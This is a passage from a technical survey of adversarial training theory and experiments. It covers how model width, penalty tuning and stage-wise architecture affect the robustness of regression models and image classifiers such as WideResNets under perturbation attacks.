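The first term is the clean error, and the other two grow with the norm of the coefficients. The best linear predictor under attack is therefore a shrunken copy of $\beta$, even with unlimited data, as Javanmard and colleagues proved.

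They then let $n$ and $p$ grow together and plotted clean test error against $p/n$. For small $\epsilon$ the curve shows ordinary double descent, with a peak near $p/n=1$. As $\epsilon$ grows, the peak moves to larger $p/n$. A short calculation suggests why. If coefficients that fit every training label exactly shrink by a small fraction $t$, each error grows from zero to $t|y_i|$, while the attack's contribution falls from $\epsilon\|\theta\|$ to $(1-t)\,\epsilon\|\theta\|$. The training loss goes down if $\epsilon\|\theta\|$ exceeds the average size of the labels. When $p$ is barely larger than $n$, an exact fit needs very large coefficients, so shrinking them lowers the loss. With more parameters, an exact fit needs smaller coefficients, and interpolation can again be optimal.

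Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022) proved in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* that, with more parameters than examples and small enough perturbations, adversarial training returns the interpolating solution of smallest norm. As the perturbation size $\epsilon$ grows, the solution abruptly stops interpolating at some value above zero. By contrast, ridge regression, which penalises the squared norm of the coefficients, only approaches the interpolating solution as the penalty vanishes.

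The 2020 paper does not fully support the claim for which Hassani and Javanmard cite it, that overparametrisation makes adversarially trained linear models less robust. Its double-descent curves show clean error, and moderate adversarial training lowered this error among overparametrised models. A linear model also ties the number of parameters to the number of inputs, so increasing $p$ changes the task as well as the model's size.

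They make a similar claim for Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*. That paper compares regularised with unregularised models of the same size, and its regression models have no adversarial training at all. The labels are noiseless, $\beta$ has length 1, and the attacker may only move inputs at right angles to $\beta$, which leaves the true answer unchanged. Let $a$ be the model's error along $\beta$ and $b$ the length of its coefficients at right angles to $\beta$. The adversarial risk is

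$$a^2+(1+\epsilon^2)\,b^2+\sqrt{\tfrac{8}{\pi}}\;\epsilon\,b\sqrt{a^2+b^2}.$$

The clean error is $a^2+b^2$. A ridge penalty increases $a$ and reduces $b$. With no noise and no attack, the increase in $a$ raises the error more than the reduction in $b$ lowers it, so the best penalty is zero. Under attack, $b$ contributes more to the error, so a nonzero penalty helps.

Their formula can be used to calculate how much regularisation helps. With twice as many parameters as examples and $\epsilon=0.4$, the interpolating model has an adversarial risk of 0.77. The best ridge penalty lowers this to 0.75 but raises the clean error from 0.50 to 0.52. With eight times as many parameters as examples, the interpolating model's risk is 1.09, and the best penalty lowers it to about 1.00. A model that always predicts zero also has a risk of 1, so regularisation helps here mainly by pushing the model's predictions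 close to zero.

Their classification results do involve adversarial training. In logistic regression with eight parameters per example, weakening the ridge penalty well past the point of 100% robust training accuracy raised both clean and robust test error. Stopping early avoided much of this damage. Surprisingly, flipping some of the training labels did too, because the model could then no longer separate the data perfectly, although a well-chosen ridge penalty always worked better.

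Extra features do not always hurt linear models. Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, found settings in which adversarial error follows a double-descent curve, and others in which it grows without limit as the number of features increases, even though clean error goes to zero. The effect of extra features also depends on the type of attack. Suppose $m$ inputs carry the same signal and the model gives each a weight of $1/m$. The Euclidean norm of the weights is $1/\sqrt m$, so Euclidean attacks become weaker as $m$ grows. An attack that limits the change to each input separately does not weaken, because its effect depends on the sum of the absolute weights, which stays at 1.

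For models that do fit noisy labels exactly, Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, proved a result that holds for any number of parameters. The target can be any function of a given smoothness. Without an attack, some interpolating estimators approach the target as fast as any estimator can, but under attack none of them does. The attacker can move a test input onto a nearby training point, where an interpolating estimator reproduces that point's noise. The worst noise within the attacker's reach grows with the number of training points there, so additional data can make an interpolating estimator less robust.

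Since the law of robustness covers only models that fit noise, Peng and Yang's result is a reason to prefer models outside its scope. It does not explain Hassani and Javanmard's curves, however, because, as Peng and Yang point out, the estimator there does not interpolate. (Hassani and Javanmard hold $\epsilon$ fixed while the dataset grows without limit, so Ribeiro and colleagues' theorem about small enough perturbations need not apply.)

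### The random features model under attack

Hassani and Javanmard keep the linear target and Gaussian inputs. The input $x$ has $d$ independent standard Gaussian entries, and the label is $y=\beta\cdot x+\xi$, where $\beta$ has length 1 and the noise $\xi$ has variance $\tau^2$. The predictor is now a random features model with $N$ hidden units:

$$f(x)=\sum_{\ell=1}^{N}\theta_\ell\,\phi(w_\ell\cdot x),\qquad \phi(z)=\max(z,0)-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} .$$

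The random vectors $w_\ell$ have length 1. The constant in $\phi$ gives every hidden unit an average output of zero, which matches the labels. Training chooses the output weights $\theta$ to minimise

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}\big(y_i-f(x_i+\delta_i)\big)^2 .$$

The attacker has the same $\epsilon$ in training and at test time. The objective has no ridge penalty, although the proof adds a tiny one for technical reasons and then takes it to zero.

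Hassani and Javanmard let $N$, $n$ and $d$ go to infinity with $N/d$ and $n/d$ fixed. In this limit the adversarial risk converges to a fixed value, even though the data and the hidden units are random. The main advantage over linear regression is that $N$ can grow without changing $d$, and therefore without changing the task.

### How the proof works

The proof first finds the worst perturbation. A hidden unit responds linearly to a perturbation unless its input crosses zero. The vectors $w_\ell$ are nearly orthogonal, so a small perturbation cannot push many units across zero, and those that do cross contribute almost nothing. The network is therefore close to linear in the perturbation, and the attack again adds $\epsilon$ times a gradient length to the size of the error. This length is nearly the same for almost all training points, so a single quantity $G$ can replace the individual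 lengths.

The next step replaces the hidden units with something simpler. Write $W$ for the matrix with rows $w_\ell$. The vector of hidden outputs behaves like

$$\tfrac12\,Wx+\sqrt{\tfrac14-\tfrac{1}{2\pi}}\;u ,$$

where $u$ is Gaussian noise independent of $x$. Each unit thus contributes a linear part and a curved part, and the curved part acts as pure noise. This property is called Gaussian equivalence. Hassani and Javanmard had to prove it afresh for adversarial training, because earlier proofs required smooth activation functions and a simpler loss. With it, the clean error and the gradient length become

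$$s^2=\tau^2+\big\|\tfrac12W^\top\theta-\beta\big\|^2+\Big(\tfrac14-\tfrac1{2\pi}\Big)\|\theta\|^2,\qquad G^2\approx\tfrac14\|W^\top\theta\|^2+\tfrac14\|\theta\|^2 .$$

The adversarial risk is given by the linear regression formula with $G$ in place of $\|\theta\|$. The network is in effect a linear predictor with coefficients $\tfrac12W^\top\theta$. The $\|\theta\|^2$ terms come from using nonlinear units to approximate a linear function, and they increase the error and make the output steeper.

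To find which $\theta$ training selects, Hassani and Javanmard use the convex Gaussian min-max theorem. It applies to problems that minimise over one vector and maximise over another, where the two vectors interact through a large Gaussian matrix. The theorem replaces the matrix with two independent Gaussian vectors, and the new problem has almost the same solution. As the dimensions grow, the new problem depends on these Gaussian vectors only through averages that settle to fixed values. This leaves a min-max problem over five numbers, which a computer can solve quickly.

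The final formula takes in $N/d$, $n/d$, $\tau^2$ and $\epsilon$. Solving the small problem gives the clean error $E$ and a ratio $q=\epsilon G/\sqrt E$, which compares the effect of the attack with the typical size of the error. The adversarial risk is

$$E\Big(1+2\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\;q+q^2\Big).$$

Part of $E$ is the lowest clean error that $N$ random units could reach with unlimited data. This minimum exceeds the noise $\tau^2$ by 0.145 when $N=3d$, by 0.04 when $N=10d$ and by 0.012 when $N=30d$, so the gain from adding units quickly becomes small. The rest of $E$ and the ratio $q$ depend on how the model uses its limited data.

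### What the curves show

Most of the curves are for three training examples per input dimension ($n/d=3$). When $\epsilon$ is close to zero, they reproduce ordinary double descent. The risk peaks at $N/n=1$ and is lowest as $N/n$ goes to infinity, so the largest model is best.

Under attack, the peak lies above $N/n=1$ and moves to higher $N/n$ as $\epsilon$ grows, as it did for linear regression. The attack also changes where risk is lowest. With noiseless labels and $\epsilon$ up to 0.5, adversarial risk is lowest at a finite $N/n$ above 1, in the overparametrised regime, and rises beyond it. The same happens with $\tau^2=0.5$ for $\epsilon$ up to 0.05.

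With more data, the best network size is smaller relative to $n$. At $\epsilon=0.1$, one set of curves shows the lowest risk at an $N/n$ below 1 once $n/d$ reaches 10. In another set, with $n/d$ at 100 or 1,000, the risk rises with $N/n$ over the whole plotted range. "Underparametrised" only means that $N$ is smaller than $n$, so the term can be misleading here. With $n/d=100$ and $N/n=0.1$, the network already has ten hidden units per input dimension, and adding more can reduce the lowest attainable clean error by at most 0.04.

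Under strong attacks ($\epsilon \geq 1$), however, the risk starts at $1+\tau^2$ for a network with almost no hidden units, rises to a peak and then falls. It stays above its starting value, which is the risk of always predicting zero, so adversarial training does worse than this constant prediction at every model size. Hassani and Javanmard call this result somewhat surprising.

The theory covers only the infinite limit, and the error in its first approximation shrinks slowly, roughly as $d^{-1/6}$, so it needed checking at realistic sizes. Hassani and Javanmard ran gradient descent on the adversarial loss with $d=100$, $n=300$ and $\tau^2=0.5$, and the average risks agreed closely with the theoretical curves.

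### Which attack sizes are informative

The result for strong attacks is less surprising once one asks how well any predictor could do. Suppose a predictor knows the true coefficients $\beta$ exactly. With $\tau^2=0.5$ and $\epsilon=1$, its adversarial risk is

$$0.5+2\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\sqrt{0.5}+1\approx2.63 .$$

Always predicting zero gives 1.5, so predicting with the true coefficients is much worse here than ignoring the input. At $\epsilon=0.1$, the same formula gives about 0.62 for the true coefficients, well below 1.5. The table adds two other attack sizes and the best shrunken copy of $\beta$, all with $\tau^2=0.5$.

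| Attack size $\epsilon$ | True coefficients | Best multiple of them | Always zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.62 (0.94 times $\beta$) | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.31 | 1.14 (0.64 times $\beta$) | 1.50 |
| 1 | 2.63 | 1.50 (0.03 times $\beta$) | 1.50 |
| 2 | 6.76 | 1.50 (zero) | 1.50 |

The third column is also a lower limit for random features models, because their nonlinear units can only add to the error and gradient length of the linear predictor they approximate. At $\epsilon=1$, no such network can beat predicting zero by more than about 0.001, regardless of its size or the amount of training data. A network trained on finite data almost inevitably does worse than this limit. Without noise, the possible improvement at $\epsilon=1$ is slightly larger, since the best multiple of $\beta$ reaches 0.90, compared with 1 for predicting zero.

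The curves for $\epsilon\ge1$ are therefore little evidence of whether width harms robustness, because the task at those attack strengths leaves almost nothing to learn. The weak-attack curves are much better evidence, because a good predictor exists there and adding units beyond some point still makes the trained predictor worse.

### Attacks that leave the true label unchanged

Strong attacks are so damaging in this model partly because they can change the correct answer. The signal $\beta\cdot x$ has a standard deviation of 1, so moving $x$ by 1 along $\beta$ changes the signal by one standard deviation, but the loss still uses the original label. Attacks on images, by contrast, are supposed to leave the correct class unchanged.

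In *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026) study "consistent" attacks, which leave the true class unchanged. The true class depends on the sign of $w_\star\cdot x$, and a consistent attack may only move $x$ at right angles to $w_\star$. Let $\hat w$ be the trained weights and $\hat w_\perp$ the part of them at right angles to $w_\star$. A consistent attack of Euclidean size $\epsilon$ can shift the classifier's score by at most $\epsilon\|\hat w_\perp\|$, so it can change the prediction only if this is at least $|\hat w\cdot x|$. With noiseless labels and Gaussian inputs, the restriction has the same effect as multiplying the attack size by $\|\hat w_\perp\|/\|\hat w\|$. If the trained weights have a correlation of 0.9 with the true ones, this factor is 0.44.

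Vilucchio and colleagues measured three kinds of error:

- The *robust error* is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong under the worst attack of any kind.
- The *consistent robust error* allows only consistent attacks, and includes inputs that the classifier gets wrong without an attack.
- The *consistent boundary error* counts only inputs that the classifier gets right until a consistent attack changes its answer.

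The consistent robust error is the clean error plus the consistent boundary error, since leaving an input alone counts as a consistent attack.

To vary the number of parameters, Vilucchio and colleagues assumed that $d$ hidden variables determine the label while the classifier sees $p$ noisy features. Once $p$ exceeds $d$, the additional features contain only noise, but the noise in every feature shrinks as $p$ grows, so the informative ones become more accurate. Gaussian equivalence links this set-up to random features models, with $p$ corresponding to $N$. The attacker perturbs the hidden variables. For each setting, the researchers tuned the ridge penalty and the attack size used in training.

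As $p/n$ increased, the robust error and the consistent boundary error stayed level or rose slightly, while the consistent robust error fell. The clean error must therefore have fallen by more than the boundary error rose. The larger models were right more often, but an attack could change slightly more of their correct answers. Whether overparametrisation helps or hurts depends on which of these errors one reports, even with the same data, attack and training procedure.

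The calculation predicts that these trends eventually reverse as $p/n$ goes to infinity, with the consistent robust error rising and the boundary error falling. It also predicts that the correlation between the trained and true weights goes to zero, so the reversal concerns classifiers that are little better than guessing.

Two experiments tested settings outside the Gaussian theory for linear classifiers. The first replaced the linear classifier with a two-layer ReLU network, trained it in the ordinary way, and raised the number of observed features from 1,000 to 16,000. The three errors moved in the same directions as before. But the network always had 256 hidden units, so the experiment did not directly test the effect of width. The second used features computed from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images, and kept the ridge penalty and training attack fixed. The boundary error again rose with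 overparametrisation, but the consistent robust error rose or fell depending on the amount of data.

### How far the results carry over to trained networks

The frozen first layer and the linear target together favour small models. A network that could train its first layer would need only two ReLU units to represent $\beta\cdot x$, because $\max(z,0)-\max(-z,0)=z$. A random features model has to approximate the same function with many units that point in random directions. By Gaussian equivalence, it can also learn only linear functions in this limit. Extra units therefore cannot provide the benefit that Mądry and colleagues attributed to capacity, which is the ability to represent a more complicated robust solution. Hassani and Javanmard's result shows that extra parameters can harm an adversarially trained model, but in a setting where the main reason for expecting them to help does not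 apply.

It also matters that Hassani and Javanmard studied regression. Squared error penalises larger wrong outputs more, so predicting zero is a safe choice. A classifier has no such safe choice, because the scale of its scores does not affect its decisions. The results on linear classification suggest that overfitting under attack is not limited to regression, but they do not show that Hassani and Javanmard's curves would have the same shape for a classifier. In Vilucchio and colleagues' tuned models, the robust error rose only slightly, if at all.

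The most important limitation may be how regularisation is set. Hassani and Javanmard compare models of different sizes with the same $\epsilon$ in training and no ridge penalty, yet the best amount of regularisation changes with size. In Donhauser and colleagues' regression models, the best ridge penalty grew with the number of parameters per example. Adversarial training does not automatically supply this extra regularisation. Ribeiro and colleagues showed that, for small enough perturbations, it merely selects the interpolating solution with the smallest norm. A separate penalty could therefore matter most under weak attacks, where the curves are most informative. Part of the measured harm may come from regularising the larger models too little, which could also affect Wu and colleagues' comparison of wide and narrow networks at a fixed penalty weight.

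## Whether wide networks lose robustness once the penalty is retuned

Wu and colleagues checked whether too little regularisation explained their result. They trained networks of three widths at six penalty weights each. Wider networks were less stable at every shared penalty weight, but the widest network had the highest robust accuracy when each width used its best penalty weight.

### Correct images and stable images

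A robust image must be both correctly classified and stable. A WideResNet-34-10 that Wu and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with TRADES at $\lambda=6$ had a clean accuracy of 84.90%, a perturbation stability of 67.25% and a robust accuracy of 54.18%. Subtraction gives the size of the other groups:

| | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 54.18% | 30.72% |
| Wrong | 13.07% | 2.03% |

The attack causes the network to misclassify about 31% of the images, all of which it otherwise gets right. It misclassifies about another 13% with or without the attack.

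Wu and colleagues argue that clean accuracy trades off against stability, rather than against robust accuracy as researchers usually describe it, since robust accuracy requires both clean accuracy and stability. Raising $\lambda$ makes predictions more stable but lowers clean accuracy, and robust accuracy peaks at an intermediate $\lambda$.

The stable-but-wrong figure may be too high. If it is right, 87% of the wrong predictions were stable, compared with 64% of the correct ones. PGD alone could produce this gap, because it searches for perturbations that raise the loss on the correct label, and when a prediction is already wrong, it can raise that loss without changing the prediction. Any such error would inflate the measured stability of narrow networks most, because they misclassify more images.

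### One penalty weight for all widths

The main experiment used 34-layer WideResNets with widening factors of 1, 5 and 10, trained with TRADES for 100 epochs. To limit overfitting, Wu and colleagues halved the learning rate after every epoch from the 75th on. They tested with 20 steps of PGD at $\epsilon=8/255$ and averaged three runs. The table gives robust accuracy and stability in per cent.

| $\lambda$ | Robust, factor 1 | Robust, factor 5 | Robust, factor 10 | Stable, factor 1 | Stable, factor 5 | Stable, factor 10 |
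|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 47.81 | 54.45 | 54.18 | 69.33 | 68.27 | 67.25 |
| 9 | 48.01 | 55.34 | 55.29 | 71.92 | 70.66 | 69.08 |
| 12 | 47.87 | 55.61 | 55.98 | 73.33 | 72.00 | 70.18 |
| 15 | 47.15 | 55.49 | 55.96 | 73.79 | 72.87 | 70.87 |
| 18 | 47.02 | 55.43 | 56.43 | 74.63 | 73.77 | 72.04 |
| 21 | 46.26 | 55.31 | 56.07 | 75.17 | 74.15 | 72.11 |

Stability falls with width in every row. Wu and colleagues attribute this to steeper functions, citing a lemma for lazy training whose bound on the local Lipschitz constant grows with the square root of the width. But robust accuracy rises by at least six points from factor 1 to factor 5 in every row. From factor 5 to factor 10, it falls only at $\lambda=6$ and $\lambda=9$, by 0.27 and 0.05 points, which is less than the spread of about 0.4 points between runs at factor 10.

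Much of the fall in stability comes from misclassified images. Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy gives the stable share of the correctly classified images. At $\lambda=6$ this share is 62.7% at factor 1, 64.5% at factor 5 and 63.8% at factor 10. At all six penalty weights, the share at factor 10 is higher than at factor 1 but 0.7 to 1.2 points lower than at factor 5. The comparison is imperfect because wider networks correctly classify some harder images, which are probably easier to attack. Still, the steady decline in overall stability does not mean that a wide network's correct predictions are less stable than a narrow network's.

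The results with the min-max loss ($\lambda=1$, with the rise in loss as the penalty) are clearer evidence against width. Robust accuracy at the three widths was 47.99%, 50.87% and 50.12%, while the share of correctly classified images that were stable fell from 62.1% to 59.3% and then 58.5%.

For TRADES, even the small loss of robust accuracy at factor 10 depends on the attack. Wu and colleagues also tested their networks with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which works on differences between class scores, and with FAB and Square Attack, two of the components of AutoAttack. These are the results at $\lambda=6$:

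| Attack | Factor 5 | Factor 10 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 54.50% | 54.23% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 53.14% | 54.02% |
| FAB | 52.13% | 52.68% |
| Square | 56.79% | 57.64% |

The narrower network scores higher only under PGD. The same happened on CIFAR-100, a dataset of the same size with 100 classes. At $\lambda=6$, factor 10 scored 0.25 points lower under PGD and higher under the other three attacks. The finding that widening from 5 to 10 lowers robust accuracy under TRADES is therefore based on a difference within the noise, measured with an attack known to overestimate robustness.

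### A separate penalty weight for each width

The best penalty weight under PGD was 9 at factor 1, 12 at factor 5 and 18 at factor 10. These weights gave robust accuracies of 48.01%, 55.61% and 56.43%. Those are gains of 0.20, 1.16 and 2.25 points over the shared setting of $\lambda=6$, which had therefore hurt the widest network most.

Stability at the three best settings was almost identical, at 71.92%, 72.00% and 72.04%, but clean accuracy increased with network width, from 73.78% to 81.59% and then 82.21%.

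The wider network also does better when the two are compared at equal clean accuracy. Factor 5 with $\lambda=9$ and factor 10 with $\lambda=15$ both have a clean accuracy of about 82.8%, but the wider network is slightly more stable (70.87% against 70.66%) and has a higher robust accuracy (55.96% against 55.34%). A shared $\lambda$ hides this advantage because it gives the wider network more clean accuracy and less stability. A larger penalty trades some of that clean accuracy for stability.

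Wu and colleagues found the same pattern with the min-max loss. To strengthen the penalty they had to raise $\lambda$ above 1, which gives the clean loss a negative weight. At $\lambda=2$, the training loss is twice the adversarial loss, minus the clean loss. They set the penalty to zero whenever the attack failed to raise the loss. From the narrowest network to the widest, the best values of $\lambda$ were 1.25, 1.75 and 2, with robust accuracies of 49.24%, 54.36% and 55.78%. They tried no value above 2, so the widest network might have done better with a larger $\lambda$.

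On CIFAR-100, factor 10 reached 32.98% under PGD at $\lambda=18$, while the best result at factor 5 was 31.57%. The effect was weaker in DenseNet, where each layer receives the outputs of the earlier layers in its block. DenseNet's width depends on its growth rate, the number of channels each layer adds. At a growth rate of 12, $\lambda=6$ was the best of three settings under PGD. At a growth rate of 64, $\lambda=12$ was the best, but only 0.34 points better than $\lambda=6$.

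PGD also overstates the benefit of retuning. Raising $\lambda$ from 6 to 18 in WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 improved robust accuracy under all four attacks, by 2.06 points under PGD, 1.38 under FAB, 0.55 under Carlini–Wagner and 0.40 under Square. At the settings that were best under PGD, width factor 10 beat factor 5 by 0.7 to 1.5 points, depending on the attack.

How much extra penalty a wide network needs also depends on the rest of its training. Adversarial weight perturbation perturbs the network's weights as well as the images during training. With this method, WideResNet-34-10 did best at $\lambda=12$, but only 0.33 points better than at $\lambda=6$ (59.34% against 59.01%), and it did worse at $\lambda=18$ than at $\lambda=6$. Perturbing the weights probably has some of the same effect as a larger penalty.

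### Width Adjusted Regularization

Tuning $\lambda$ on a wide network takes a lot of compute, because testing each value requires a full run of adversarial training, so researchers had usually tuned it on small networks and reused the value on large ones. Wu and colleagues proposed Width Adjusted Regularization, which instead transfers the ratio of the clean loss to the penalty, assuming that the best ratio is about the same at every width.

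The method has two stages. The researcher first tunes $\lambda$ by hand on a thin network and records the ratio $\zeta$ of clean loss to penalty once training has converged. Wu and colleagues used a widening factor of 0.5 and found a best $\lambda$ of 6, with $\zeta=30$. The wide network then starts training with $\lambda=0$, and each step does the following:

1. Attack the current images, and compute the clean loss $\ell_{\text{nat}}$ and the penalty $\ell_{\text{rob}}$.
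2. Adjust the penalty weight:

$$\lambda_t=\max\!\Big(\lambda_{t-1}+0.1\,\big(\zeta-\ell_{\text{nat}}/\ell_{\text{rob}}\big),\,0\Big).$$

3. Update the network's weights to lower $\ell_{\text{nat}}+\lambda_t\,\ell_{\text{rob}}$.

If the penalty is too large relative to the clean loss, the ratio is below $\zeta$ and $\lambda$ rises. If the penalty is small enough, $\lambda$ falls, and training concentrates on clean accuracy.

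The final values of $\lambda$ were 9.12, 14.37 and 16.43 for width factors 1, 5 and 10, close to the hand-tuned 9, 12 and 18. Robust accuracy under PGD was within 0.05 points of the hand-tuned result at every width. For factor 10, the method took 50 GPU hours, 18 for the thin network and 32 for one run of the wide one. Trying six values by hand took 192 GPU hours.

Under AutoAttack, a WideResNet-34-10 trained this way reached 54.73%, compared with 53.08% for the standard TRADES model, a figure Wu and colleagues took from a public leaderboard. The standard model had a different learning-rate schedule, so the 1.65-point gain may not come entirely from the penalty. With extra unlabelled images, the method reached 60.02% with WideResNet-28-10 and 61.84% with WideResNet-28-20, so doubling the width still helped when the penalty was adjusted.

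### Where in the network the width goes

The three stages of a WideResNet normally share one widening factor. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, varied each stage's width separately and found that extra width helped in the early stages and hurt in the last.

The three stages of WideResNet-34-10 have 160, 320 and 640 channels, so the last stage has about three quarters of the weights. Widening the whole network therefore adds most of the new parameters to that stage.

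Huang and colleagues first varied depth, training 125 networks on CIFAR-10 with the min-max loss. Each network had 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 residual blocks in each of its three stages. The standard design, with 5 blocks per stage, ranked 45th under 20-step PGD. The best network had 9, 7 and 1 blocks in its successive stages and half the parameters of the standard design. The top five networks all had only 1 or 3 blocks in the last stage.

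For width, they changed one stage at a time and kept the other two at a factor of 10. Narrowing either of the first two stages lowered robust accuracy. Narrowing the last stage raised it until the factor fell below 4. The network with factors of 10, 10 and 4 had 17 million parameters and reached 54.99% under PGD, compared with roughly 52% for the standard network. They then scaled this pattern up and down:

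| Factors by stage | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5, 2.5, 1 | 1.07 million | 80.61% | 50.90% |
| 5, 5, 2 | 4.27 million | 84.31% | 54.07% |
| 10, 10, 4 | 17.05 million | 87.00% | 54.99% |
| 15, 15, 6 | 38.33 million | 87.68% | 55.33% |
| 20, 20, 8 | 68.12 million | 88.12% | 55.35% |

With this placement, greater width never lowered robust accuracy, even though the training loss stayed the same. But the gains ran out, as the last two rows differ by 30 million parameters and only 0.02 points of robust accuracy.

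These experiments also complicate the link between width and stability. Narrowing the last stage made the network more stable, as Wu and colleagues' results would suggest. Narrowing either of the first two stages made it less stable. Huang and colleagues had derived an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of a network with random Gaussian weights, which for fully connected layers is

$$\prod_j\big(\sqrt{h_{j-1}}+\sqrt{h_j}\big)\,\sigma_j ,$$

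where $h_j$ is the width of layer $j$ and $\sigma_j$ the standard deviation of its weights. The bound falls when any layer becomes narrower, so it cannot explain why only the last stage benefits, and they acknowledge that narrowing the early stages did not always have the predicted effect. The bound also grows with width only if $\sigma_j$ stays fixed. A common way of choosing starting weights sets $\sigma_j=\sqrt{2/h_{j-1}}$. In layers of equal width each factor is then $2\sqrt2$, however wide the layers are.

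Their final comparison was between WRN-34-R, the network with factors of 20, 20 and 8, and an ordinary WideResNet-34-12 with nearly the same number of parameters. Under AutoAttack, WRN-34-R scored 50.03% with the min-max loss and 53.46% with TRADES, while the ordinary network scored 49.18% and 51.83%. On ImageNet, narrowing the last stage of a ResNet-50 and widening the rest to compensate raised accuracy under PGD from 30.48% to 31.14%.

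The networks were matched on parameters but not on computation. Early layers apply their filters at many more positions in the image, so each weight there requires more computation. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2022) reports 19.1 billion operations per image for WRN-34-R and 9.6 billion for WideResNet-34-12. Part of WRN-34-R's advantage may come from the additional computation.

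### Deep and narrow networks

Huang, Lu and colleagues repeated the search on a larger scale, training 512 networks with different widths in the three stages. They found no substantial correlation between total width and robust accuracy. How the width was distributed across the stages mattered more, and the best networks had widening factors in a ratio of about 2 to 2.5 to 1. At equal computation, deep and narrow networks did better than shallow and wide ones. Robust accuracy peaked when blocks made up about 70% of the combined total of blocks and widening factors, summed over the stages, and fell quickly above that share.

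Their smallest network of this kind, WRN-A1, has 14, 14 and 7 blocks with widening factors of 5, 7 and 3. It was more robust than WideResNet-70-16, which has 14 times as many parameters and needs eight times as much computation.

Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, looked for a similar rule on ImageNet. They randomly sampled networks of about 26 million parameters, divided the number of channels in each stage by its number of blocks, and averaged this ratio over all stages except the last. A standard ResNet-50 has 64, 128 and 256 channels and 3, 4 and 6 blocks in its first three stages, so its average ratio is 32. The most robust networks had average ratios between 7.5 and 13.5. WRN-A1, which came from a separate search on CIFAR-10, has an average ratio of 10.9 by the same formula.

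WRN-34-R does not fit this rule, because it is more robust than WideResNet-34-12 despite its higher ratio (96 compared with 58). The studies agree much more about the last stage. *RobArch* (2023) also found that four-stage networks were more robust when the number of blocks grew from stage to stage and then dropped sharply in the last. That agreement makes it hard to treat width as a single quantity with one effect on robustness.

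### What retuning leaves open

Wu and colleagues' data show that widening a network to factor 10 need not make it less robust. The wide network offers a slightly better trade-off between clean accuracy and stability, though an unsuitable penalty weight can waste that advantage. At any given penalty weight the wider network is still less stable, so it needs more regularisation to benefit from its width. The benefit is modest. At the best settings, widening from factor 1 to factor 5 gained 7.6 points, and widening from 5 to 10 gained only 0.8.

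The gains from retuning also make it more plausible that too little regularisation causes some of the loss of robustness in Hassani and Javanmard's random features model. Measuring how much would require retuning that model.

The architecture studies have a related weakness. Huang, Lu and colleagues kept the TRADES penalty weight at 6 for all 512 networks. If the best weight rises with width, the fixed weight made the widest networks less robust than they could have been, and could have hidden a correlation between width and robustness. Deep, narrow networks might also lead partly because they need less regularisation.

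Huang, Wang and colleagues present changing where a network is wide as an alternative to a stronger penalty, but it is unclear from the published scores which works better. Without extra data, Wu and colleagues' retuned WideResNet-34-10 scored 54.73% under AutoAttack, while WRN-34-R, trained with the usual penalty weight, scored 53.46%. With 500,000 extra images, WRN-34-R scored 61.56%, compared with 60.65% for Wu and colleagues' method on a WideResNet-34-15. The training schedules differed, and neither group retuned the penalty for a network with a narrow last stage. Combining the two remedies might improve robustness further, or they might both correct the same lack of stability.

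*NERO-Net* (2026) objects more broadly to such studies because adversarial training makes it difficult to isolate what the architecture contributes. In Wu and colleagues' table, for example, changing one training setting reverses the order of width factors 5 and 10 under PGD.

It is also uncertain how far the best values of $\lambda$ carry over to other training procedures. In *Robust Alignment* (2026), the best weight for TRADES was about 6 to 8, far below the 18 that Wu and colleagues found for their widest network. Many researchers do not tune this weight. *SORA*, for example, uses the original recommendation of 6 in all its TRADES experiments.

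## How initialisation and training length change the effect of width

Wu and colleagues found that the wider networks they trained were less stable at any fixed penalty weight, and explained this with a theorem about how steep wide networks can be. Zhu, Liu and colleagues used similar mathematics in *Robustness in deep learning* (2022) but reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that beyond a certain width, extra units make a network less sensitive to perturbations. Much of the disagreement comes from the size of the initial random weights and how far training moves them.

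### The input gradient before training

Take a two-layer network with $m$ hidden units and no bias terms,

$$f(x)=\sum_{s=1}^{m}a_s\max(w_s\cdot x,0).$$

Each output weight $a_s$ is 1 or −1 at random, each entry of the hidden weight vectors $w_s$ is Gaussian with variance $\beta^2$, and the input $x$ has $d$ entries and length 1. A hidden unit adds $a_sw_s$ to the gradient if $w_s\cdot x$ is positive, and nothing otherwise. On average half the units are active, the squared length of $w_s$ is $d\beta^2$, and the random signs make the cross terms cancel. The mean squared gradient is therefore

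$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_x f\|^2=\frac{md\beta^2}{2}.$$

Before training, the convention for choosing the starting weights determines whether wider networks are steeper. The gradient grows like $\sqrt m$ if $\beta$ is the same at every width, but if $\beta^2=2/m$, the mean squared gradient is $d$ at every width.

The output grows in proportion to the gradient. The output's mean square is $m\beta^2/2$, so the typical gradient is $\sqrt d$ times the typical output for any $m$ and $\beta$. To first order, a perturbation of length about $1/\sqrt d$ can therefore change the sign of the output at any width. For an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 2% of the input's length.

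### A bound that rises with width

Wu and colleagues' theorem, Lemma 4.2 in their paper, is about lazy training. It covers a fully connected ReLU network with $H$ layers of width $m$. Training leaves the first and last layers fixed and keeps each of the other weight matrices within $R/\sqrt m$ of its starting value. With high probability, the gradient of the loss $L$ then satisfies

$$\|\nabla_x L(f(x'),y)\|_2=O(\sqrt{mH})$$

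at every point $x'$ within a Euclidean distance $\epsilon$ of a given input. The proof writes the gradient as a product of weight matrices and on-off patterns of the units. It bounds this product at the starting weights, then shows that small changes to the weights and the input cannot add much.

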